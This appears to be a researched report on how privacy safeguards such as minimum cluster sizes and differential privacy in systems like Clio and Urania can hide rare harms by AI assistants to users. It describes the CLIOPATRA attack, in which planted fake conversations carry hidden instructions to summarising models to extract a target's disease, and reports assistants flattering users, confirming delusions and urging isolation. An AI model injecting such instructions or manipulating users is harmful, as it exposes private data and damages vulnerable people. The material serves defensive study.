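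The June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series on AI's role in the economy, reported two changes that may help (Anthropic, 2026). The company had begun sampling data at a higher rate, which should capture more rare cases, and had introduced a classifier that labels each conversation's output, which adds information beyond the user's request. But it made these changes to study economic life, and a label for what a conversation produced doesn't necessarily record how the assistant treated the user.

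The 2026 pilot also showed how hard it is to find mistakes in results when nobody can check the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes questions that worked well on a public dataset but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had distorted the descriptions.

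Despite the 94% figure, Anthropic is cautious about clusters in its guidance for the pilot. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a small group might appear in one run and not in the next. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its consumer app cover several topics. A few harmful replies in a long conversation about work could therefore be hidden under the work topic. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and then using clusters to explore each category.

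## What differential privacy hides and what it still shows

With a minimum cluster size of 50, analysts see a cluster of 50 conversations but never one of 49. Under differential privacy, which usually works by adding random noise, a small group can still show up, depending on how much noise the company adds and whether anyone knew in advance what to count.

### The definition

Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Software analyses each dataset, with some randomness in the process, and publishes a result. The software satisfies *(ε, δ)-differential privacy* if, for every such pair of datasets and every set E of possible results,

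Pr[result in E with the conversation] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in E without it] + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. When δ is zero, researchers call the guarantee *pure* differential privacy. Otherwise δ should be tiny. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), who wrote *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* to explain the protections in the 2020 US census, point out that a program could publish the whole dataset with probability δ and still satisfy the definition. The usual advice is to keep δ much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

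The guarantee covers the published output, not the conversations on the company's servers. Later work that uses only the output cannot weaken the guarantee, but further analyses of the same data do, because their epsilons add up. Two analyses at ε = 1 give a total of 2.

Differential privacy does not try to prevent every unwelcome inference. Kifer and colleagues use the example of a study, begun in the 1950s, that established the link between smoking and cancer. An insurer may charge a young smoker more because of that link, but the study did not breach the smoker's privacy, since the smoker was never in it. Similarly, a differentially private analysis could show that an assistant tends to flatter lonely people without exposing any one of them.

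### Adding noise to a count

The simplest method is the *Laplace mechanism*. The software computes the true count and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes numbers exponentially less likely the farther they are from zero. The scale of the noise is the *sensitivity* (the most that one record can change the count) divided by ε. *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014) gives the chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction as e^(−εt/sensitivity).

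Adding or removing one conversation changes a count of conversations by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. At ε = 1, the chance of an error above 3 is e^(−3), or about 5%, so a true count of 20 will usually be published as a figure between 17 and 23. At ε = 0.1, the same 5% chance applies to errors above 30, so a true count of 20 could easily be published as 0 or 45.

The noise is the same size however large the dataset or the count. An error of 3 is 15% of a count of 20 but 0.003% of a count of 100,000. For this reason, a presentation of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists the greater effect on small groups as a hazard.

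In the running example, random sampling makes the number of cases vary by about three times as much as privacy noise at ε = 1 does. If the company instead labelled all 100 million of the day's conversations, the true count would be 2,000, and even the noise at ε = 0.1 would usually change it by no more than 1.5%. A company can therefore have both strong privacy and an accurate count if it pays to process more data and its classifier labels the conversations correctly.

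### The limit on detecting a group

Suppose someone sees only the published output and wants to know whether the data contain a particular group of m harmful conversations. Any test for this has a *false-alarm rate*, the chance of a positive result when the group is absent, and a *power*, the chance of a positive result when it is present. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on such tests for a single record, under which every test must have either many false alarms or low power.

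The limit for a group follows from removing its conversations one at a time. Under pure differential privacy, each removal can reduce the probability of a yes by at most a factor of e^ε. After m removals the group is gone, and the probability of a yes is the false-alarm rate. Therefore

power ≤ e^(mε) × false-alarm rate.

For the 20 cases in the running example's sample and ε = 0.1, the multiplier is e^2, or about 7.39. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, no test can detect the group more than about 7.4% of the time. This is the same figure that Kifer and colleagues give for one record at ε = 2, because only the product of m and ε matters. Allowing a δ of one in a million would raise the limit by less than 0.01 percentage points.

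The Laplace mechanism reaches this limit. To keep false alarms to 1%, an analyst would have to ignore any noisy count below about 39, and a true count of 20 produces a noisy count above that 7.4% of the time. A cleverer analysis could not detect the group more often without raising more false alarms. If an intruder and the company's own safety team both see only the published figures, the limit applies equally to both, so a setting that hides these 20 people from the intruder also hides them from the safety team.

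At ε = 1 the multiplier becomes e^20, about 485 million. Power cannot exceed 100%, so the bound no longer restricts it. An analyst who raises the alarm at a noisy count of about 4 would miss a true count of 20 less than once in ten million attempts.

| Epsilon | Noise range (95% of the time) | Highest power the bound allows for 20 cases | Cases a noisy count needs for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
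| 0.1 | ±30 | 7.4% | 63 |
| 0.2 | ±15 | 55% | 32 |
| 0.5 | ±6 | over 99.9% | 13 |
| 1 | ±3 | over 99.9% | 7 |

*All figures assume a false-alarm rate of 1% and compare the group with a true count of zero.*

Analysts can also choose the power they want and calculate the smallest epsilon that could allow it, as *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) does for business statistics. For 95% power with 20 cases, epsilon must be at least ln(95)/20, or about 0.23. So whether differential privacy hides a group of this size depends almost entirely on the epsilon the company chooses.

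### Choosing which categories to publish

These calculations assume that the analysts already have a category to count. If they write the list of categories in advance, the software can publish a noisy count for each one, including those with no cases. The list reveals no private information because it does not depend on the data.

If the categories come from the conversations, the list of published categories can expose someone. A category about an assistant urging a village's only vet to leave her husband identifies her even if noise is added to its count. Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Differentially private partition selection* that the software must add noise to each count and also use a differentially private method to choose which categories to publish. A common method counts the people or conversations in each category, adds noise, and publishes only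 the categories whose noisy counts exceed a threshold.

*Urania*, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio, uses one version of this method to choose keywords. If each conversation has one label, the threshold is

(1/ε) × ln[(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / ((e^ε + 1)δ)], rounded up.

With ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, the threshold is 14. Differential privacy can therefore reveal small groups that an ordinary minimum would hide. Twenty conversations with the same label would pass about 99.8% of the time, but a minimum cluster size of 50 would hide them.

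However, this advantage is fragile. For a sample of one million, δ should be well below one in a million. If δ is one in a billion, the threshold rises to 20, and 20 cases pass only about 27% of the time. If each conversation can have five labels instead of one, the threshold at the original δ rises to 66, and 20 cases have almost no chance of passing.

The cases also need the same label. A model that writes its own labels might call one case "discouraged family contact", another "encouraged isolation" and a third "relationship advice". If the 20 cases were spread over seven labels, each label would have about three, and none would pass the threshold. An analyst who had thought of the harm beforehand could put all the cases under one label and publish a count close to 20. So a company can often count a harm privately if it has named the harm in advance, but discovering an unnamed harm is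 much harder.

Counting many named harms can also require more noise, depending on how the analysts ask about them. If a classifier gives every conversation one of 50 labels, adding a conversation changes only one count, and at ε = 1 each count is still usually within 3 of the true number. If the analysts instead ask 50 separate yes-or-no questions, and one conversation could get a yes to all of them, each count needs 50 times as much noise and is usually within about 150 of the true number. They could avoid this by using different conversations for each question, but each sample would then contain fewer cases.

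*Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (Chen, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to publish more of the rare categories. Each user has a limited amount of weight to divide among the items in their data, and the software publishes items whose total weight, plus noise, passes a threshold. The basic method divides the weight equally, which wastes much of it on items already far above the threshold. The new method moves some of the excess to rarer items without weakening the privacy guarantee.

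The tests mostly treated words as items. On posts from the discussion site Reddit, with ε = 1, the basic method published 4,062 words and the best version of the new method published 6,215, a gain of just over half. But the data contained about 150,000 distinct words, so roughly 96% remained unpublished. On Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, the new method published about 29 million of 1.8 billion distinct words. Many of the missing words probably appeared in only one or two users' data, and any method with this guarantee has to hide such words. The improvement helps items near the threshold, which might include a group of 20, but it does not help a group of three.

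### Protecting one conversation or one person

So far, a "record" has meant one conversation. A company can instead define it as everything one person contributed, which researchers call *user-level* differential privacy. The difference is large for frequent users. *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits* (2025) states the general rule that an ε guarantee for one record becomes a kε guarantee for k records. With ε = 1 per conversation, a person with 30 conversations has a guarantee of only ε = 30, which is almost no protection.

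The multiplication that lets analysts detect 20 harmed people therefore also exposes one person with 20 conversations. In the earlier example, an assistant urges a woman in 300 conversations to cut off her family. If the company protects only single conversations, a count of this behaviour would come out close to 300. The analysts would see the harm, but the count would come entirely from her conversations.

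To protect the whole person, the noise has to cover the most that one person can add. If the software counts up to k harmful conversations per person, the sensitivity is k and the noise grows in proportion:

| Most conversations counted per person | Noise range at ε = 1 (95% of the time) |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 |
| 5 | ±15 |
| 30 | ±90 |
| 300 | ±900 |

The software has to limit how many conversations each person can contribute, because no finite amount of noise could hide someone who might contribute any number. A high limit requires enough noise to obscure a small count, while a low limit discards real cases. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that can choose such limits automatically. It aims for the 83rd percentile of what each record contributes, which reduces the influence of roughly the top sixth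 of records. This is a sensible compromise for a chart of popular topics, but if each record held one person's conversations, it would reduce the contribution of someone whom an assistant had manipulated every night for a month.

Counting people instead of conversations keeps the noise low. If the running example's 20 cases come from 20 people, the count is still about 20, give or take 3. But the woman with 300 conversations counts only once, and the noise makes a true count of one look the same as zero. Four women like her would produce a true count of four, which an analyst who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would detect only slightly more than half the time.

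The company can recover some information about repeated harm by counting how many people had one harmful conversation, two to nine, or ten or more. Each person falls into only one group, so the noise in each count stays within about 3. The counts would clearly show 30 people with ten or more harmful conversations each. They could not reveal a harm that happened to one person, however severe, because user-level privacy is meant to hide any one person's data.

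### How Urania works

*Urania* tries to discover topics that nobody has named, and to do so with differential privacy at every stage. It has four steps:

1. As in Clio, one model summarises each conversation and another turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one. In ordinary k-means, as *CLIOPATRA* explains, a single unusual conversation could pull a centre towards itself and reveal something about its contents.
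3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those below a threshold. For the rest, it samples some conversations, and a model picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
4. A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

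The last step improves privacy over Clio, which relies on a model to leave out private details, because the model that writes the descriptions in *Urania* receives none. However, *Urania* guarantees privacy only for single conversations and leaves user-level protection as an open problem.

The fixed keyword list makes rare harms hard to find. The researchers have a model shorten a longer list to the most representative words, favoring common ones if necessary. A word that fits 20 conversations in a million is unlikely to stay on the list. An analyst could add "encourages isolation" by hand, but only if they already knew to look for that harm.

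Even if such a keyword existed, 20 cases would rarely make it one of the most frequent in a large cluster. Noise can also easily throw off a keyword's count by 15 at ε = 1, because each conversation can add five keywords.

### What happened as privacy tightened

The researchers tested the system on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its summaries with those from a simplified, non-private copy of Clio. *Topic coverage* is the share of topics in the non-private summaries that also appeared in the private ones. *Cosine similarity* measures how close two summaries are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

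| Privacy setting | Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keywords | Topic coverage | Clusters | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 0.907 | – | 0.759 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 | about 3,700 | 0.750 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 | about 3,300 | 0.749 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 | – | 0.748 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 | about 300 | 0.774 |

Topic coverage fell by nearly 90% from the weakest privacy setting to the strongest, and the number of clusters fell by more than 90%. The early part of the decline is the most worrying for rare harms, because coverage fell by 36% between the "very low" and "low" settings while the number of clusters fell by only 11%. The researchers suspect that private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not identify which kinds in their tests.

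The bound on group detection does not explain these losses, because nothing in the definition of differential privacy required most of the topics to disappear. Each run also used an epsilon of 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list, so the "high" setting had a total epsilon of about 5. At that level, the bound would allow a test to detect even a single conversation 99% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate.

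The topics disappeared because of how this algorithm searches for clusters. With a smaller epsilon, private k-means produced fewer usable centres, and some of those were so far from any conversation that no conversation joined them. Better private clustering might keep more topics at the same epsilon, and the researchers propose this as future work. Google was still presenting the framework in June 2026, in Pravilov's (2026) conference talk *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*.

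### Why the average similarity stayed high

Average similarity stayed near 0.75 throughout and was highest at the setting that lost the most topics. This is because the researchers matched each private summary to its closest non-private summary and averaged the similarities, so topics that vanished from the private summaries were left out of the average.

Suppose the non-private system finds ten topics, including one about an assistant telling people to stop taking their medication. The private system finds only three: programming, travel and health. Each has a close match among the original ten, so the average is high, and it would be just as high if the medication topic had never existed. A comparison in the other direction, from each non-private summary to its closest private one, would reflect the missing topics, but it would give a rare and severe harm no more weight than any other topic.

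Language models that judged the summaries also tended to overlook missing detail. Knop and Liu (2025), two of *Urania*'s developers, report in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that these judges preferred the private summaries up to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were more concise and focused. But the private summaries could be very vague. One described a conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", and the researchers suggest that "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. When a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the judges were generally choosing between poor descriptions.

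### Small groups also lose accuracy in training

Training a machine-learning model with differential privacy can also reduce its accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They used the standard method, which computes how each training example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size (*clipping*) and adds noise to the total.

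In one experiment, researchers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, but cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, which were still plentiful. With differential privacy, at an epsilon of about 6, it recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. Gradient clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise.

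A typical batch of 256 training examples contained only two or three 8s. The model was worse at recognising them, so each 8 produced a larger change to the model, and clipping removed more of that change. The remainder was small compared with the noise. The researchers found similar accuracy gaps for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

How much accuracy a group loses under differential privacy depends on its size, but also on the model, the privacy method and how complicated the group's data are. In one test on photographs of plants and animals, a model trained with differential privacy did well on reptiles despite having few examples of them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one case in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and 68 for an underrepresented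 one. It also reports datasets in which the minority did not always lose more.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy in machine learning, describes partial remedies for this unequal effect. Some methods use different clipping limits for different groups, and an alternative training framework called PATE affected groups less unequally at similar privacy levels. Setting a limit for each group requires knowing the groups, and analysts face the same difficulty with a harm that no one has named.

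These experiments tested model training, so they do not show how much a usage study that counts conversations would miss. They are relevant if a company uses differential privacy to train a harm classifier on its users' conversations. Such a classifier could be accurate on common kinds of harm and still miss rare ones. The 8s in the experiments made up almost 1% of the digits, roughly 450 times the rate of manipulation in the running example.

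### Secure hardware

Differential privacy protects the output, but someone still has to process the original conversations. Google has built a system that does this inside *trusted execution environments*, processors designed to keep data secret even from the people who operate the computer. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google's Recorder app uses the system.

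If a user opts in, their phone encrypts some of their transcripts before uploading them. A key service running in secure hardware releases the decryption keys only to programs that the phone has approved, and anyone can inspect the published code. A small language model then labels each transcript, and the software releases noisy totals at ε = 1. The developers can change the question the model answers about each transcript as often as they like, because the privacy guarantee comes from the noise in the totals.

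One of Cheu and colleagues' sample questions is whether the user is frustrated. A company could also ask whether the assistant encouraged the user to distrust their family, and receive a noisy count without any employee seeing a conversation. Differential privacy works well for this kind of task because the analysts have named the harm. The quality of the answer would depend on the model, and the model in Recorder has only 4 billion parameters. Cheu and colleagues are adapting the system for models with more than 20 billion.

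Secure hardware changes who can see the data, but the noise still hides the same things. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question designed to single out one user would reveal nothing about that person. This protects users from a prying developer but also prevents the system from reporting a harm to one user.

The protection also depends on how phones upload their data. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the protection as user-level, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the software treats each upload as a separate record. A team that wants to protect everything a person does in a week therefore has to schedule the uploads carefully. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the software combine a person's uploads and to offer an optional minimum number of devices per group, which would bring back the familiar cut-off. The hardware can still leak information through patterns such as timing and memory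 use.

Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes another design, which combines secure hardware with cryptography so that users need to trust any single part of the system less. Tandon (2026) presented the Recorder approach at a conference in June, in a talk also called *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*. According to her slides, the aim is a system in which people never see an individual user's data.

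That aim makes rare harms harder to investigate. If such a system reported about 20 cases of manipulation, nobody at the company could open one to check whether the model had labelled it correctly, read what the assistant had written, or find the person it had harmed.

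## How well the thresholds protect privacy

A company accepts that a minimum cluster size will hide cases like the 20 in the running example because it expects the minimum to protect users' privacy. Tests of Clio and similar systems suggest that these systems rarely leak private information from ordinary conversations, but that an attacker who plants fake conversations can sometimes extract another user's medical history. The tests provide little evidence about how much of the protection comes from the minimum cluster size.

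### What exposure would mean

Suppose an assistant persuades several people in a small town to stop taking psychiatric medication, and a published description of their conversations mentions the town. Neighbours might guess who they are, and an employer might hold it against them. A fraudster would learn where to find people who trust an assistant over their doctors. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) lists discrimination, harassment and targeted phishing among the possible results of such leaks.

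Fear of exposure could also stop people from asking about domestic violence, addiction or immigration law. Mehta doesn't measure this effect. If it occurs, vulnerable people lose a source of help and disappear from the data that could show how an assistant treats them.

### Harm to a group in which nobody is named

A minimum cluster size protects individuals by making them hard to single out, but it doesn't protect them from a description that harms the whole group. Suppose 60 pupils at a religious boarding school ask an assistant about leaving their faith, and their cluster passes a minimum of 50. A description that identified the school would name no pupil, but staff might question every pupil there. If the school has 80 pupils, staff would also know that any one of them had a 75% chance of being in the cluster. A cluster of 60 people out of a million swimmers would not expose its members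 in this way. The risk depends on what share of a recognisable group is in the cluster, which a minimum size doesn't measure.

Clio has other defences against this. Tamkin and colleagues treat anything that identifies a 100-person village or a 15-person business as private, and the automated audit should remove it, but they list group privacy as a remaining risk. Anthropic counts small-group disclosure as a harm but exempts findings about large populations, such as the finding that some Claude users are job hunting. It leaves other concerns about groups to the design and approval of each study.

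In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 panellists made a similar distinction, agreeing that accurate predictions about people outside a dataset are a matter for "a broader ethical framework", not for measures of disclosure. Such predictions can still hurt people. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) cites researchers who showed in 2009 that they could infer a Facebook user's sexual orientation from their social network. A study of manipulation could create a similar risk. If it found that people who write in a certain way are easily flattered, a fraudster could use the finding to target people who were never in the study.

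Neither a minimum nor differential privacy would prevent this, just as neither would have kept insurers from learning that smoking causes cancer. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) states that differential privacy does not protect a secret that appears in many people's records, such as a link that a whole social group has shared.

### Clio's own privacy tests

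Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate text from 5,000 Claude conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). The lowest acceptable score was 3, for details that might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of Claude's summaries of them. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

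Most of the improvement therefore came before the software applied any minimum. The later steps mattered too, because 1.5% of a million summaries is 15,000, far too many to publish one by one. But the test doesn't separate the effect of the minimum from the effect of describing many conversations at once.

The result for cluster descriptions is also less certain than it looks. Tamkin and colleagues assume an average of 100 conversations per cluster when they estimate Clio's costs. If the clusters in this test averaged the same size, the test covered only about 50 descriptions, and a system that leaked private information in nearly 6% of descriptions would still have had a 5% chance of passing.

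The rating model was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 descriptions. The researchers created the unsafe half of that set by inserting fictional private details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. A model that detects an inserted name may still miss a combination of ordinary details that identifies one person. Clio also uses the rating model to remove unsafe descriptions, so a weakness in the model would affect both the filter and the test of the filter.

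### Planted strings

Mehta tested for a cruder kind of leak. *CanaryBench* consists of 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics, about 60% of which contain a *canary*, a unique string such as a fake email address. Software groups the conversations and describes each cluster, and a canary that appears word for word in a description counts as a leak. When the descriptions quoted sample conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with canaries leaked at least one. No leaks remained after Mehta dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything in the descriptions that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary.

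The high leak rate is weak evidence about Clio because Clio's model paraphrases instead of quoting. Mehta chose quotation as a realistic way for such a system to fail.

Mehta tested the two defences only in combination, but the deletions seem to have provided nearly all the protection. All 32 clusters that met the minimum contained canaries. If these were the same clusters as in the first run, at least 30 of them leaked then and would probably have leaked again with the minimum alone.

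The minimum cut the number of clusters analysts could see from 54 to 32, although the 22 lost clusters contained only about 7% of the canaries. Almost all of the loss was in small topics, where a rare harm would be.

### An attack with fake conversations

*CLIOPATRA* tests Clio's design against an outside attacker who wants to know which disease a particular person has mentioned to an assistant. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, as well as the minimum cluster size, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker can also open accounts, use the same models as the system, and read the cluster descriptions. If only staff can read the descriptions, the attacker also needs help from a curious employee.

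The attack uses fake conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions to the models that write the summaries. If the software groups them with the target's conversation, the cluster can meet the minimum even though only one of its conversations is real. The cluster's description may then reveal the target's disease.

The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's system. They mixed 100 artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public dataset. One version of the attack always gave an answer, guessing if necessary, while a cautious version answered only when a description seemed to reveal the disease. Guessing the disease from the known age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time.

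| Models used in the copy of Clio | Correct when always answering | Share of targets the cautious attack answered | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, extraction from up to 65% of conversations with nearly 100% precision, comes from the Qwen version. Clio's instructions were written for Claude, and the attack was least effective against the Claude version. Even with that version, the attacker learned 17 people's diseases and could be confident of the answers.

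Larger datasets made the attack harder because the fake conversations were less likely to land in the same cluster as the target's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious attack worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is imprecise because it represents only two people out of 100. Other models offered less protection. Among 100,000 conversations, the fakes joined the target's cluster in 36% of cases with Qwen and 5% with Claude. Anthropic's studies are larger than any of these datasets, so a small company running this kind of analysis on a few thousand conversations would be taking a much greater risk than Anthropic.

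Across the four versions, the cautious attack extracted diseases from 163 descriptions when the attacker knew five symptoms. The automated auditor rated none of these descriptions unacceptable and gave the top score to more than half, on the grounds that age, gender and common medical conditions do not identify anyone. That is true for a reader who knows nothing about the target, but this attacker knew enough to recognise the person.

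Whether this counts as a failure by Clio's own standard is disputed, since its instructions to the models mention names, locations and phone numbers but not diseases. The researchers reply that Clio's claim to preserve privacy is much broader. They also extracted secret software access keys from 56 of 100 artificial coding conversations, although each conversation had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

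### The outside audit and the dispute over it

In the threat model it published in August 2026, Anthropic calls an attack using fake conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The company announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The fake conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a tight enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

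Sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. In the running example, each conversation has a 1% chance of entering the sample. Even if the attack still worked on 2% of sampled targets, it would succeed against a given conversation about once in 5,000 attempts. People who often return to a subject are more exposed, because they have more conversations that might enter the sample.

The attacker would also have to plant about 5,000 conversations in a day for 50 to be sampled. A well-funded group could do this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes industrial-scale campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. It also reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by about 90 to 99%. However, an attack on one person's privacy would need far less traffic and might be harder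 to notice.

Human review is less certain to stop the attack. A disguised version, which made the description look like an unrelated request, worked on 25% of targets with Claude models, almost as many as the open version. Only about 15% of the disguised version's descriptions contained the target's age, gender or symptoms. The researchers counted these details but did not report testing the attack with human reviewers.

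Anthropic also commissioned an audit, because it hopes to give more outside researchers access after its 2026 pilot. It gave the pilot's clusters and threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The auditors identified nobody and found no violation of the threat model. But they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimums.

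*CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit assumed too weak an adversary, and this is a real limit on what the audit can prove. The threat model assumes an outsider who works only from published results, and the auditors received clusters from finished studies, when it was too late to plant anything. The audit is good evidence that an ordinary reader could not easily identify people in those three datasets, but it is not evidence about the attack in dispute. Although *Urania* had earlier reported that a different attack on a system like Clio mostly failed, one team's failure does not establish that a system is safe.

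The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted in *Research highlight*, points out that experts have known for decades that minimum group sizes are vulnerable to people who can add records. He accepts that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, given its sampling and restricted access, but he wants companies to specify which attackers they are guarding against and justify their defences, a kind of analysis his consultancy offers. Anthropic's threat model does some of this. Its reasons for dismissing the risk from fake conversations are plausible, but a test on a real study, with volunteers as targets, would be better evidence.

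### Should a company lower a minimum that attackers can defeat?

If attackers can get past the minimum by adding fake conversations, a company has some reason to lower it and see more of the harm. The minimum protects a target only until an attacker adds enough fakes, but it reliably hides the 20 harmed users from honest analysts because those users can't supply the missing conversations.

The minimum still limits what most readers of cluster descriptions can learn about small groups, since most of them don't plant fakes. Lowering it would expose more to every reader, and an attacker would need fewer fakes. The argument is stronger against the choice of number, because none of these tests compares different minimums. They provide no evidence that 50 is much safer than the 15 conversations and five accounts that Handa and colleagues used. Mehta proposes testing values from 10 to 100.

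The case for a lower minimum is stronger for counts than for descriptions. Anthropic notes in its appendix that readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction. If a study reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, the remaining one must have shown high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. By the same reasoning, a company could often report that about 20 conversations in a million contained manipulation without describing any of them. It would still need to be careful with narrow categories, since a count of one for a named village could expose someone.

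### Would formal privacy be better?

Another response to the attack is to replace the minimum with differential privacy. The *CLIOPATRA* researchers favour this, and one of them, Peter Kairouz, also helped develop *Urania*. They attacked a simplified version of *Urania* and measured how many of the cautious attack's answers were right:

| Models | Clio | *Urania*, epsilon 50 | *Urania*, epsilon 25 |
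|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer trust what it revealed. This worked much better than the automated audit. But at an epsilon of 25, the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, because it allows one conversation to make a result up to 72 billion times more likely. Noise disrupted this attack, but a different one might do better.

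Smaller epsilons give real guarantees, but *Urania* lost most of its topics at those settings, so analysts looking for an unnamed harm would see even less than they do with Clio. For a harm they have already named, a noisy count at an epsilon of 1 would resist this kind of attack better than a minimum does. Even an attacker who had planted every other conversation in the category would learn little about whether the target's was in the category too. But the fakes would still distort the count. If there were 20 real cases of manipulation and someone planted 50 more, analysts would see about 70.

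## Counting a known harm with classifiers

A company that has defined a harm in advance can count cases that would never form a cluster. A classifier checks every conversation in the sample before any grouping, and the company counts the ones it flags. In the running example, a perfect classifier would flag 20 of the one million conversations, a rate of 1 in 50,000, even if the 20 users discussed 20 different subjects. The company could publish that total, with or without added noise, without describing anyone's conversation.

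Real classifiers make mistakes, and when a harm is rare, a small error rate can produce far more false cases than true ones.

### The disempowerment study

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, labelled about 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer app, all from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. It takes three forms:

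- *Reality distortion potential*: the assistant might distort what the user believes, for example by confirming a delusion.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending messages exactly as the assistant wrote them.

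The researchers also rated four conditions that might make these harms more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority. Each of the seven scales ran from "none" to "severe".

These categories overlap with manipulation but are broader. Reality distortion most often happened through flattering agreement with the user's existing beliefs, which is manipulation when it does harm. But an assistant can also write a requested script for a difficult conversation without exploiting any weakness. In its summary of the study, Anthropic emphasises that users usually sought these replies and accepted them with little resistance.

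The analysis had three main stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations on each scale. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. The researchers call these cases *actualised*.
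3. Opus summarised the relevant behaviour, and Clio's method grouped the summaries into clusters.

The rates come from the second stage, before any grouping:

| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe value judgement distortion potential | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Severe action distortion potential | about 1 in 6,000 |
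| Severe user vulnerability | about 1 in 300 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Actualised value judgement distortion | none found |

At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential. That rate is 38 times the 1 in 50,000 rate of manipulation in the running example. The study is therefore evidence that classifiers can measure uncommon harms, but it does not test them on one that rare.

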